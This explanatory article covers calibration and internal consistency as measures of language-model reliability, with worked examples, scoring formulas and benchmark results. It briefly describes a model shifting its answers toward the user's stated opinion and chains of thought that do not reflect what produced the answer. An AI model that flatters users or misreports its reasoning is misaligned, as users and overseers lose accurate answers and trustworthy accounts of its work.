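# Calibration and internal consistency as measures of reliability in model-generated reasoning

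## What calibration and internal consistency measure

Most current language models can write out reasoning before they answer, and they will usually state how confident they are if asked. Neither the reasoning nor the stated confidence is guaranteed to be accurate, since a model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. Calibration and internal consistency help people judge how far to rely on a model's output. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Internal consistency is how well its outputs agree with one another.

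Since no model can be expected to always be right, the realistic aim, according to Moore (2026) in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, is a model that faithfully reports the probability that it is correct. Without a probability they can rely on, users may trust faulty outputs or doubt accurate ones. Internal consistency has a practical advantage, because scoring calibration requires an answer key, while comparing a model's outputs with each other often does not, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

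### One answer, and what might support it

Suppose someone asks a model what a coat cost before a 30% discount brought its price to £84. The model writes that £84 is 70% of the original price, divides 84 by 0.7 and answers £120. When asked for its confidence, it gives 0.9.

Anyone who can do the sum can check the answer directly, but people mostly ask models things they can't easily check. They then have only indirect evidence. They could look up how often the model has been right when it gave a probability of 0.9. They could ask the same question another fifteen times and see whether it answers £120 again. They could ask how likely it is that the old price was above £115, and the model's answer should be at least 0.9, because £120 is above £115. Or they could read the working and look for a step that doesn't follow.

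A chain of thought, or chain, is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain before answering.

A model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and each complete response is a sample. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so a low temperature gives almost all the probability to the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it more evenly. One sample might end in £120 and the next in £109.20,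 which the model gets if it adds 30% of £84 to £84.

Confidence here means any number from 0 to 1 interpreted as the probability that an answer is correct. The model stated the 0.9 itself, but people also compute confidence from token probabilities or from repeated samples. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

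The idea of calibration is older than language models, and much of its theory developed around weather forecasts. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the standard definition. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same match holds at every other level. Likewise, if a model is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are correct.

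A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow, by giving the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and gets 70% right is also well calibrated. Such a model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, however high or low the confidence is overall. Its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check.

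Internal consistency covers three relations. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer to one question, counting "£120" and "one hundred and twenty pounds" as the same answer. Probabilistic coherence, or coherence, describes whether a model's confidences on logically related questions obey the rules of probability. Step consistency describes whether the steps of one chain follow from its premises and avoid contradicting each other or the final answer. Many papers call agreement "self-consistency", but Pres and colleagues use that word for nearly any relation that ought to hold between a model's outputs.

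Their general scheme is still useful. If certain inputs stand in some relation R, the outputs should stand in a matching relation S. For example, two wordings of one question should get the same answer, and two statements that contradict each other should not both be labelled true. Their running example is a model whose answer shifts towards whatever opinion the user has expressed. Each reply looks reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares two replies.

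### Four ways the measures come apart

It would be convenient if these properties travelled together. They don't have to.

A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to each of a thousand events, and 0.1 to each event's not happening, is coherent because each pair sums to 1. If five hundred of the events happen, the model is also badly miscalibrated, because the events at 0.9 came true half the time and so did the negations at 0.1. In his published comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gives the more extreme example of a person who is coherent despite being sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of no rain on every even-numbered day.

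A model can also be calibrated but internally inconsistent. For example, a model might pick the right option on 60% of four-option questions and give a confidence of 0.6 to any option it is shown. Its calibration is perfect if we score only the options it picked. But its confidences in the four options add up to 2.4, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one option is right.

The calibration test did not detect this incoherence because it scored only one option per question. If all four options are scored, one in four is right while the confidence is 0.6, so the incoherence shows up as miscalibration. Scoring every option does not always reveal incoherence, because calibration over all options only forces the four confidences to sum to 1 on average across questions. Suppose half the questions in a test get confidences of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with the right option always among the first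 three, and the other half get 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, with the first option always right. Exactly half of the options at 0.5 are right and none of the options at 0 are, so calibration is perfect, even though the confidences sum to 1.5 on every question in the first half and 0.5 on every question in the second.

Real models can be much further out than 2.4. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mid-sized reasoning model, and asked it to state its confidence in each answer. They grouped the answers that meant the same thing and added up the confidences across the groups. The total should have been 1. It missed by 5.055 on average, and most of that must be overshoot, since a sum of confidences can't fall short of 1 by more than 1. The model was stating near-certainty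 about answers that excluded each other. (It was poorly calibrated on these questions too, so it illustrates only the incoherence.)

Agreement can fail in a simpler way, when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Researchers call this a self-consistent error. If the model answers the coat question sixteen times and wrongly gives £109.20 every time, agreement is 1, the maximum.

Using agreement as a confidence signal assumes that a model's answers vary when the model is unsure and stay the same when it isn't. Matta and colleagues explicitly assume that the share of samples giving an answer equals the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct, and they note that the literature usually leaves this assumption unstated. It is a strong assumption because the variation comes from the random draw of tokens, and whoever runs the model sets how random the draw is. At a low enough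 temperature, sixteen samples will agree on almost anything. Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a more precise estimate of how often the model produces an answer, not of how likely that answer is to be correct.

Agreement is also easy to produce. A program that answered £7 to every question would be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues, who want developers to train models for consistency, keep ground-truth data in the training objective because consistency alone has trivial solutions like this one.

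Finally, a model can reach a correct answer through a chain that doesn't support it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next step gives x = 73, which is correct. Anyone who grades only the final answer will mark this response correct. Something other than the written solution must have produced the 73, so the example also raises the question of chain faithfulness, which is whether the written chain reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from step consistency, because a chain can be free of contradictions and still have had nothing to do with the answer.

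Models often reach right answers after faulty steps. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels the individual steps of reasoning chains about a given text, 49.5% of the chains with at least one step unfaithful to that text still reached the correct answer. In one of its two examples, the model relies on memorised knowledge that happens to match the expected answer. In the other, it makes a mistake and then corrects it, which is an ordinary part of working through a problem.

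A conflict somewhere in a chain is weaker evidence against the answer than it first looks, because the faulty step may not affect the argument for that answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 chains that contained a reasoning error but still reached the correct answer. Eight errors were in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the conclusion, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the result. Only two chains had a serious gap in the argument for the answer. In one of these, about a violin with a mute on its bridge, the conclusion about a model parameter was right only because the added mass happens to shift that parameter in the direction the chain concluded. The sample is small, and the count of eight is uncertain because raters disagreed most about exploratory reasoning.

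A chain of reasoning may contain no contradictions and still be wrong, as in this example: "30% of 84 is 25.20; 84 plus 25.20 is 109.20; the coat cost £109.20." The arithmetic is correct and each line follows from the one before. The mistake is taking the discount as a share of the sale price rather than the original price, and comparing the lines with each other won't reveal it.

### Why confidences have to fit together

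The classic argument that a set of confidences should obey the probability rules goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and it treats a confidence as a price. Someone who gives P a confidence of 0.6 regards £0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if P is true. If they also give 0.6 to not-P, they will buy both that ticket and the matching one for not-P, for £1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket wins, so they collect £1 and lose £0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

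Even a small error leads to a loss: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example with confidences of 0.51 on each side, where the buyer pays $1.02 to collect $1. Confidences that sum to less than 1 also lead to a loss, because a bookmaker can buy the tickets instead of selling them. Someone with confidences of 0.4 and 0.4 would sell both tickets for £0.80 and pay out £1. The model that gave 0.6 to each of four options would pay £2.40 for a set of tickets worth £1.

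In Dawid's general definition of coherence, A is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and π is a person's probability for the event. A fair bet for that person returns c(A − π), where the stake c can be positive or negative. The person is coherent if no finite combination of such bets is certain to lose. Coherence alone implies that the person's probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up properly.

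Bets that are called off when a condition fails also give the multiplication rule. Let p be the price of a bet on A, q the price of a bet on B that is void unless A happens, and r the price of a bet on both, where each bet pays 1 if it wins. Suppose someone buys one bet on B given A, buys q bets on A, and sells one bet on both. The returns are A(B − q), q(A − p) and r − AB, where A and B equal 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. The total is r − pq whatever happens. If r is smaller than pq, this is a sure loss; if r is larger, reversing all three bets produces a sure loss. So r has to equal pq to rule out a sure loss. A model's confidence in the answer to a two-part question should therefore be its confidence in the first part times its confidence in the second given the first.

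One objection to applying the Dutch book argument to language models is that they have no money and don't buy bets. Philosophers also have doubts about the argument when it is applied to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, which has led to considerable debate over what he meant to show and whether a cogent version of the argument exists.

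A second argument for coherence, due to Bruno de Finetti, involves no betting. Each forecast receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to P and 0.6 to not-P misses by 0.4 on one and 0.6 on the other, so the total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not P is true. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to each receives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so the incoherent forecaster does worse in both cases. De Finetti showed that the betting and penalty arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, works out when other penalties can replace the squared one. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, by Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), proves a theorem of the same kind for any proper scoring rule, which is a penalty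 under which forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they really hold.

Internal consistency also matters for a more practical reason. Suppose a warehouse program returns a parcel whenever a model's confidence that the parcel is damaged exceeds 0.5. If the model gives 0.6 to "damaged" and 0.6 to "intact", whether the parcel is returned depends on whether the programmer wrote the question to ask if it is damaged or if it is intact.

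Incoherence also reveals error before anyone looks up an answer. Whatever the true probability of P, a model that gives 0.6 to both P and not-P is off by at least 0.1 on one of them. There is some evidence that incoherence also signals factual errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven frontier models (the most capable at the time) on the law of total probability, which says that the probability of A is the average of its probability if B holds and its probability if B doesn't, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a signal that the model was wrong about that item.

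### What coherence leaves open

Coherence does not establish that beliefs are reliable. Kadane's comment describes it as a very mild set of constraints, which beliefs can satisfy without modelling the events well or giving anyone else reason to share them. Someone who believes it rains on odd-numbered days can be safe from a Dutch book and still be wrong about the weather.

Dawid's paper makes the gap between coherence and calibration precise. His forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, learns what happened, and then forecasts again. Some of the days are selected for a test, by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. Dawid proves that, if the test days never run out, a coherent forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the difference between the proportion of test days with rain and the average forecast for those days will shrink to zero. When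 the test days are those with forecasts near 30%, this is ordinary calibration. So a coherent forecaster is certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

That certainty is about the forecaster's own expectations and doesn't constrain the weather. Oakes (1985), replying to Dawid, shows that for any given forecaster, the weather could follow probabilities that make the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, it could rain with probability 0.2 on each day that gets a forecast of 0.8, with the other forecasts wrong in similar ways. The forecaster would remain coherent and certain of being calibrated, but the observed frequencies would never match the forecasts.

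Dawid was disturbed that coherence forces a forecaster to give probability zero to being miscalibrated, "however strong the evidence against him might be". Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one would admit the possibility. The result shook Dawid's confidence that coherence applies universally. Kadane was less troubled, because he took the forecaster to believe only that in the infinitely far future they will have learned everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. In his view, no finite run of bad forecasts determines what happens in the limit.

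The dispute matters less for language models. Dawid writes that the dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because people apply such a system tentatively and modify or discard it once it conflicts with reality. A language model is such a system. Its users can check whether its confidences are coherent and compare them with outcomes, and they have no reason to assume that passing one check means passing the other.

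### Why calibration belongs to a set of answers

Knowing whether the answer about the coat is right doesn't show whether 0.9 was the correct confidence, since one in ten answers given at 0.9 should be wrong. Calibration depends on how often answers are right, so it is always a property of a set of answers, and it can change when the set does.

Matta and colleagues give an extreme example of this. If we keep only the questions that a perfectly calibrated model got wrong, its accuracy is zero at every level of confidence, so it is miscalibrated on that subset. The example is a little unfair, because nobody can pick out that subset without the answer key, and Dawid's theorem rules out such selections for that reason. Subsets that people can pick out beforehand are a more serious problem. A model that attaches 0.7 to everything might get 90% right on arithmetic and 50% right on law. On a test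 with equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated overall but underconfident in arithmetic and overconfident in law.

Narrowing the set to questions just like the one at hand may not solve the problem. Dawid considers a similar proposal for weather, which defines the "true" probability of rain on a given day as the frequency of rain on all days identical to it in every relevant respect. He doubts that such a selection is practically meaningful, or that different forecasters would agree on it. The same difficulty arises with the coat question, which is about percentages, is about money, and has a tempting wrong answer. The model's record at 0.9 may differ for each of those descriptions.

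## Scoring confidence against correct answers

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a tester has to choose the set before scoring. The tester collects questions with known answers, puts each one to the model, and records the confidence for each response along with a 1 if the answer is correct or a 0 if it isn't. The confidence can come from any signal that gives a number between 0 and 1.

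Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.95, and all five are correct. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.85, and only one is correct. Its average confidence is 0.9, and its accuracy is 0.6.

### Measuring the gap

To draw a reliability diagram, the tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and plots one point for each bin, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The ten answers give two points. The point at (0.95, 1.0) is just above the diagonal, so the model is slightly underconfident in that bin. The point at (0.85, 0.2) is far below the diagonal, so the model is far too confident there.

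Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the vertical distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If there are N answers, and bin b holds n_b of them with average confidence conf_b and accuracy acc_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

For the ten answers, ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.35. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by only 0.30, because the underconfidence at 0.95 offsets some of the overconfidence at 0.85, whereas ECE counts both as errors.

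Expected calibration error (ECE) also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Moore tested eleven models on six sets of questions, and two of the results have an ECE of 0.15. OpenAI's o3 was right on 98% of a set of science questions with an average confidence of 83%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 85% of a set of true-or-false questions with an average confidence of 99%. Someone who relied on o3's confidence would check correct answers unnecessarily, while someone who relied on Gemini's would accept wrong ones. Moore therefore also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

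Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

The ten answers score √(0.5 × 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.4225) = 0.461. With the same bins, this score is never lower than ECE, and it is much higher when the miscalibration is concentrated in a few bins. Papers often call both measures "calibration error", so readers should check which formula was used before comparing figures.

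### Measuring whether confidence sorts the answers

If a second model gives the same ten answers but assigns each a confidence of 0.6, all ten fall into one bin with accuracy 0.6. Both of its calibration errors are then exactly zero, a perfect score, while the first model scores terribly. Assigning 0.6 to every option of a multiple-choice question would be incoherent, however, because the probabilities would sum to more than 1.

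The Brier score takes account of both calibration and discrimination. It averages de Finetti's penalty, the squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, over all the answers:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

For the first model, the five correct answers at 0.95 each contribute 0.05² = 0.0025, the correct answer at 0.85 contributes 0.15² = 0.0225, and the four wrong answers each contribute 0.85² = 0.7225. The total is 2.925, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten answers, is 0.2925. Assigning 0.6 to every answer gives a score of 0.24. Lower is better, so the first model's good sorting of correct and wrong answers does not make up for its overconfidence.

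The score splits into parts that show why. Take a group of answers that share a confidence c and have accuracy a. Their average squared error is a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c², which rearranges to (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is the calibration gap squared. The second is the error that would remain if the confidence matched the group's accuracy exactly, and it is smallest when the group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Averaging over the groups, and writing ā for the accuracy of the whole set, gives

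Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (conf_b − acc_b)²

resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − ā)²

uncertainty = ā(1 − ā)

Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when the bins differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the fraction of answers that are correct. The split is exact when all the answers in each bin have the same confidence, and approximate otherwise.

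The first model's score is 0.2125 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.2925, and the constant's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Miscalibration raises the first model's score by 0.2125, while sorting its answers lowers it by only 0.16.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the sorting. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In terms of confidence, with ties counting as half, it is

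AUROC = P(c_i > c_j | y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + ½ P(c_i = c_j | y_i = 1, y_j = 0)

Six of the ten answers are correct and four are wrong, so there are 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 20 pairs, the correct answer has a confidence of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.85. In the other four, both have 0.85, and each tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore (20 + 2) / 24 = 0.917. The constant confidence ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

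The risk-coverage curve shows what the sorting is worth to someone who can leave some answers unused. For a threshold t, coverage is the share of answers with confidence of at least t, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage(t) = (number of answers with c_i ≥ t) / N

risk(t) = (number of wrong answers with c_i ≥ t) / (number of answers with c_i ≥ t)

Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the curve. At a threshold of 0.95, the first model has coverage of 0.5 and no errors. At 0.85, coverage is 1 and risk is 0.4. The constant offers only the second of these choices, since any threshold keeps all ten answers or none. (How to pick a threshold depends on what errors cost, which is a matter for the decision to rely on an answer.)

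### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The first model's problem is easy to fix by recalibration. Its answers with 0.85 confidence are correct about one time in five, so the tester can replace every 0.85 with 0.2 and every 0.95 with 1.0. The Brier score falls to 0.08 because the reliability term drops to zero while resolution and uncertainty stay the same.

| Confidences on the ten answers | ECE | RMS calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
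|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.461 | 0.917 | 0.2925 |
| 0.6 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 and 0.2 after recalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.08 |

Recalibration can't bring the Brier score of the constant 0.6 below 0.24, because any mapping gives all ten answers the same number and leaves resolution at zero. A model with good ranking but bad calibration is therefore better than its ECE suggests, provided there are questions with known answers to recalibrate it with.

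The 0.08 is too optimistic, though, because the tester chose the mapping using the same ten answers on which it was then scored. Suppose that on ten fresh questions the model gets four out of five right at 0.95 and two out of five right at 0.85. The original confidences would score 0.3125 and the recalibrated ones 0.24. That is an improvement, but a constant confidence of 0.6 would do just as well. The one wrong answer at the new confidence of 1.0 has a squared error of 1, which contributes 0.1 of the 0.24.

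Five answers are too few to justify an estimate of 1.0, because a model that is right 70% of the time gets all five right about one time in six. The estimate of 0.2 is no more reliable, since a 95% confidence interval for one correct answer in five runs from about 0.5% to 72%. A tester should fit the mapping on one set of questions and report the scores from another.

### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on where the tester sets the bin edges. If the bins in the example were 0.2 wide instead of 0.1, all ten answers would fall between 0.8 and 1, and ECE would drop from 0.35 to 0.30. The effect would be larger if four of the five answers at 0.95 and all five at 0.85 were correct. Average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.9, so the wide bin would give an ECE of zero, while the narrower bins would give 0.15. AUROC would be 0.22, far worse than chance, because the only wrong answer would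 be one of the more confident ones.

Splitting a bin never lowers ECE, and bins that are too narrow can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If each bin holds only one answer, its accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated model with confidences scattered very close to 0.6 would get an ECE of about 0.48. Bins have to be narrow enough that the answers in them have similar confidence, but contain enough answers to estimate accuracy reliably.

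With few answers, chance alone produces a calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model that gave five answers at 0.95 confidence and five at 0.85 would have an average ECE of about 0.11, compared with about 0.01 for five hundred answers at each level. A tester can estimate this baseline by repeatedly drawing random outcomes, using the model's own confidences as the probabilities of a correct answer, and averaging the resulting ECEs. The ECE of 0.35 in the example is far larger than chance would explain, since a model that was right 85% of the time at 0.85 confidence would get one or none of five such answers right only about once in 450 tries.

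Binning is harder with language models because they often state their confidence in round numbers. On one of Moore's question sets, 91.4% of the confidences stated by chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Many of these values fall exactly on a bin edge. Moore's formula for ECE groups a confidence of 0.9 with those between 0.8 and 0.9, while the bins in the calibration plots group it with those between 0.9 and 1. When thousands of answers have a confidence of exactly 0.9, the choice of bin can visibly change the plot.

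Models' confidence scores also tend to be high. Matta and colleagues observed near-certainty in their main model, which led to an RMS calibration error of 0.778 on their factual questions, using 20 equal bins. If almost every answer is in the top bin, calibration error mostly measures how often the model is wrong. A reliability diagram with a single populated bin can't show whether a confidence of 0.99 means something different from 0.9. Moore addresses part of this problem by giving a confidence of exactly 1 its own bin, which separates claims of certainty from everything else. AUROC does not use bins, but it works less well when many answers have the same confidence, because each tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as a guess. Matta and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.559, barely above chance.

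### Averages over unlike questions

Real models can also be underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others, like the model in the earlier arithmetic and law example. In Moore's results, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 83% on reading-comprehension questions and got 99% right. On another set, where models judged whether a supplied answer was true or deliberately false, its average confidence was 96% and its accuracy was 52%. If the two sets were pooled in equal numbers, the model would appear moderately overconfident, with 89% confidence and 75% accuracy.

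Difficulty explains much of this variation. The eleven models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across all the question sets, but they tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people.

To isolate the effect of difficulty, Moore built a test, LifeEval. A model reads a person's sex and minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US actuarial tables give the true probability for each guess. Average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. The models were more confident when the task was easier, but their confidence rose by less than the true probability did.

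Some models may have recalled the actuarial tables from training. A judge model found strong evidence of this in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's. The hard-easy effect persisted among the responses with no such evidence, so recall doesn't account for it.

Because of the hard-easy effect, a single recalibration mapping fitted on mixed questions may be wrong for both the easy and the hard ones. Testers can check for this by drawing separate diagrams by subject and difficulty, though each bin will then contain fewer answers.

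### Missing answers and mistaken graders

Some responses can't be scored because the program can't extract an answer or a confidence from them. Moore dropped these and then kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of 230 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Moore also dropped 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because there was no scoring rule agreed in advance. That is a fair reason, but dropping these responses removes cases in which a model expressed doubt, which the test was meant to detect.

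Missing answers can distort ECE because they are unlikely to be a random selection. A model that runs out of space on a hard problem is more likely to have been heading for a wrong answer. If two of the four wrong answers in the ten-answer example were cut off and discarded, ECE would fall from 0.35 to about 0.23. Testers should at least report how many responses they dropped for each model.

The grader can also be wrong. Short answers such as £120 are easy to mark, but free-text answers need a person, a program that compares wording, or another language model. Santilli and colleagues prove that grading errors unrelated to the confidence signal push AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any signal. They also show that errors correlated with the signal can systematically raise or lower its AUROC, and that more data won't remove this distortion.

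Answer length can make a confidence signal seem better at detecting errors than it is. One common signal is the probability of the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Each factor is below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower confidence. Some graders measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer and penalise extra words, so they tend to mark longer answers wrong. When a correct but wordy answer gets low confidence and is marked wrong, the evaluation counts it as an error that the signal detected, even though the answer was correct.

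In the ten-answer example, a single grading error can also move AUROC in either direction. If the grader wrongly rejects the only correct answer at 0.85 confidence for being wordy, AUROC rises from 0.917 to 1. If it instead rejects one of the correct answers at 0.95, AUROC falls to 0.80.

Santilli and colleagues scored eight confidence signals with seven graders, on four models and four datasets. Changing the grader changed which signals performed best. They also tested answer length as a confidence signal. It was competitive under the graders that compare wording or numerical representations of meaning, but came last when a language model graded the answers.

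Four people each marked 450 of the answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most closely. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges, but say they should first be checked against human marks on the task at hand. They warn that using the same model to grade answers and supply the confidence scores could bring back correlated errors. They also raise, but don't test, the possibility that a judge might favour a style of writing that goes with high stated confidence.

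### When the test contains mostly wrong answers

Testers interested only in failures sometimes compute calibration error on the wrong answers alone. In that subset acc_b is zero in every bin, so each gap |acc_b − conf_b| equals conf_b and ECE is just the average confidence. On the four wrong answers in the example, ECE is 0.85 for the original model, 0.6 for the constant, and 0.2 for the recalibrated model. A model that gave 0.01 confidence to every answer, right or wrong, would have a lower ECE than all three. AUROC can't be computed, because there are no correct answers to compare with.

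The average confidence on wrong answers is a useful measure if a report labels it as such. A low value could mean that the model assigns less confidence to wrong answers than to correct ones, or that it assigns low confidence to all its answers.

The calibration errors that people quote most often come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark built by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes its 2,500 very hard academic questions. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question entered human review only if several frontier models had failed it, or had done no better than chance if it was multiple choice. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, every model tested had accuracy below 10% and an RMS calibration error above 80%. Because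 so few answers were correct, those errors measured little besides confidence. They showed that the models were confident on questions they couldn't answer, but not whether the models were better calibrated on ordinary questions.

### Calibration errors of frontier models

Accuracy on the benchmark has since risen a great deal. On Scale Labs' leaderboard in late 2026, the most accurate model gets 54.80% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 39%. The second most accurate gets 46.50% right, with an error of 20%, by far the lowest among the leaders. Scale Labs asks each model for an answer and a confidence, grades the answers with OpenAI's o3-mini, and computes RMS calibration error.

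The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces some of the leaderboard's results as of 1 May 2026, including those for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.7. The February 2026 version of *Humanity's Last Exam* adds results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro. For comparison, the last column below gives the calibration error each model would have if it claimed certainty on every question, which is roughly the share of questions it got wrong.

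| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google DeepMind) | 46.44% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.32% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.56% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.20% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 34.44% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 31.64% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.37% | 67% | 76% |

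Gemini's calibration error of 51% is close to what it would get by claiming certainty on every question. GPT-5.4 Pro is slightly less accurate but much better calibrated. The leaderboard's top model has an error of 39%, which is a smaller improvement than it first seems, because claiming certainty every time would give it an error of only about 45%. The second model has an error of 20%, compared with about 54% if it always claimed certainty, so its stated confidence does depart from near-certainty.

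Even that result does not show whether the second model assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Its calibration error could be low because its confidence separates the two well, or because it assigns confidence near 0.5 to nearly every answer. An AUROC or a Brier score would distinguish these cases, but the leaderboard gives only accuracy and calibration error. The table also omits at least one newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Scale Labs lists at 46.12% accuracy with no calibration error.

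Because calibration error depends on accuracy, it is an awkward measure to include in a safety ranking. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests, one of which measures miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. If a model that is always 100% confident raises its accuracy from 10% to 50%, its calibration error falls from 90% to 50%. Its risk score on that test would improve, even though it would still be certain of its wrong answers.

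Errors in the answer key also inflate the measured calibration error. The organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's own team partly replicated the finding. If a tenth of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with complete confidence would show a 10% calibration error. This problem was minor when models failed nearly every question, but it matters more as they improve, because errors in the key will account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. The team now maintains a version that it corrects and updates.

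The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, a medical benchmark in which 16 models diagnosed 200 radiology cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". At high confidence, a correct diagnosis earned full points and a wrong one lost the same number, while "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, although Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

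The rule penalizes confident errors heavily, as intended, but it doesn't necessarily reward an honest probability. If the loss matches the gain at every level of confidence, a model with probability p of being right expects to score s(2p − 1) when it stakes s points. Whenever p is above one half, the expected score is highest at the largest stake, so a model that is 60% sure should claim full confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is a proper scoring rule. Under it, the same model expects a penalty of 0.24 if it states 0.6 and 0.40 if it states 1.0.

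## Choosing a confidence signal

A reliability diagram or a Brier score needs a number for every answer. A tester can get one from a single response by asking the model for it, computing it from token probabilities or the model's internal activity, or measuring the length of the chain. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer of £120 to the coat question.

### Asking the model

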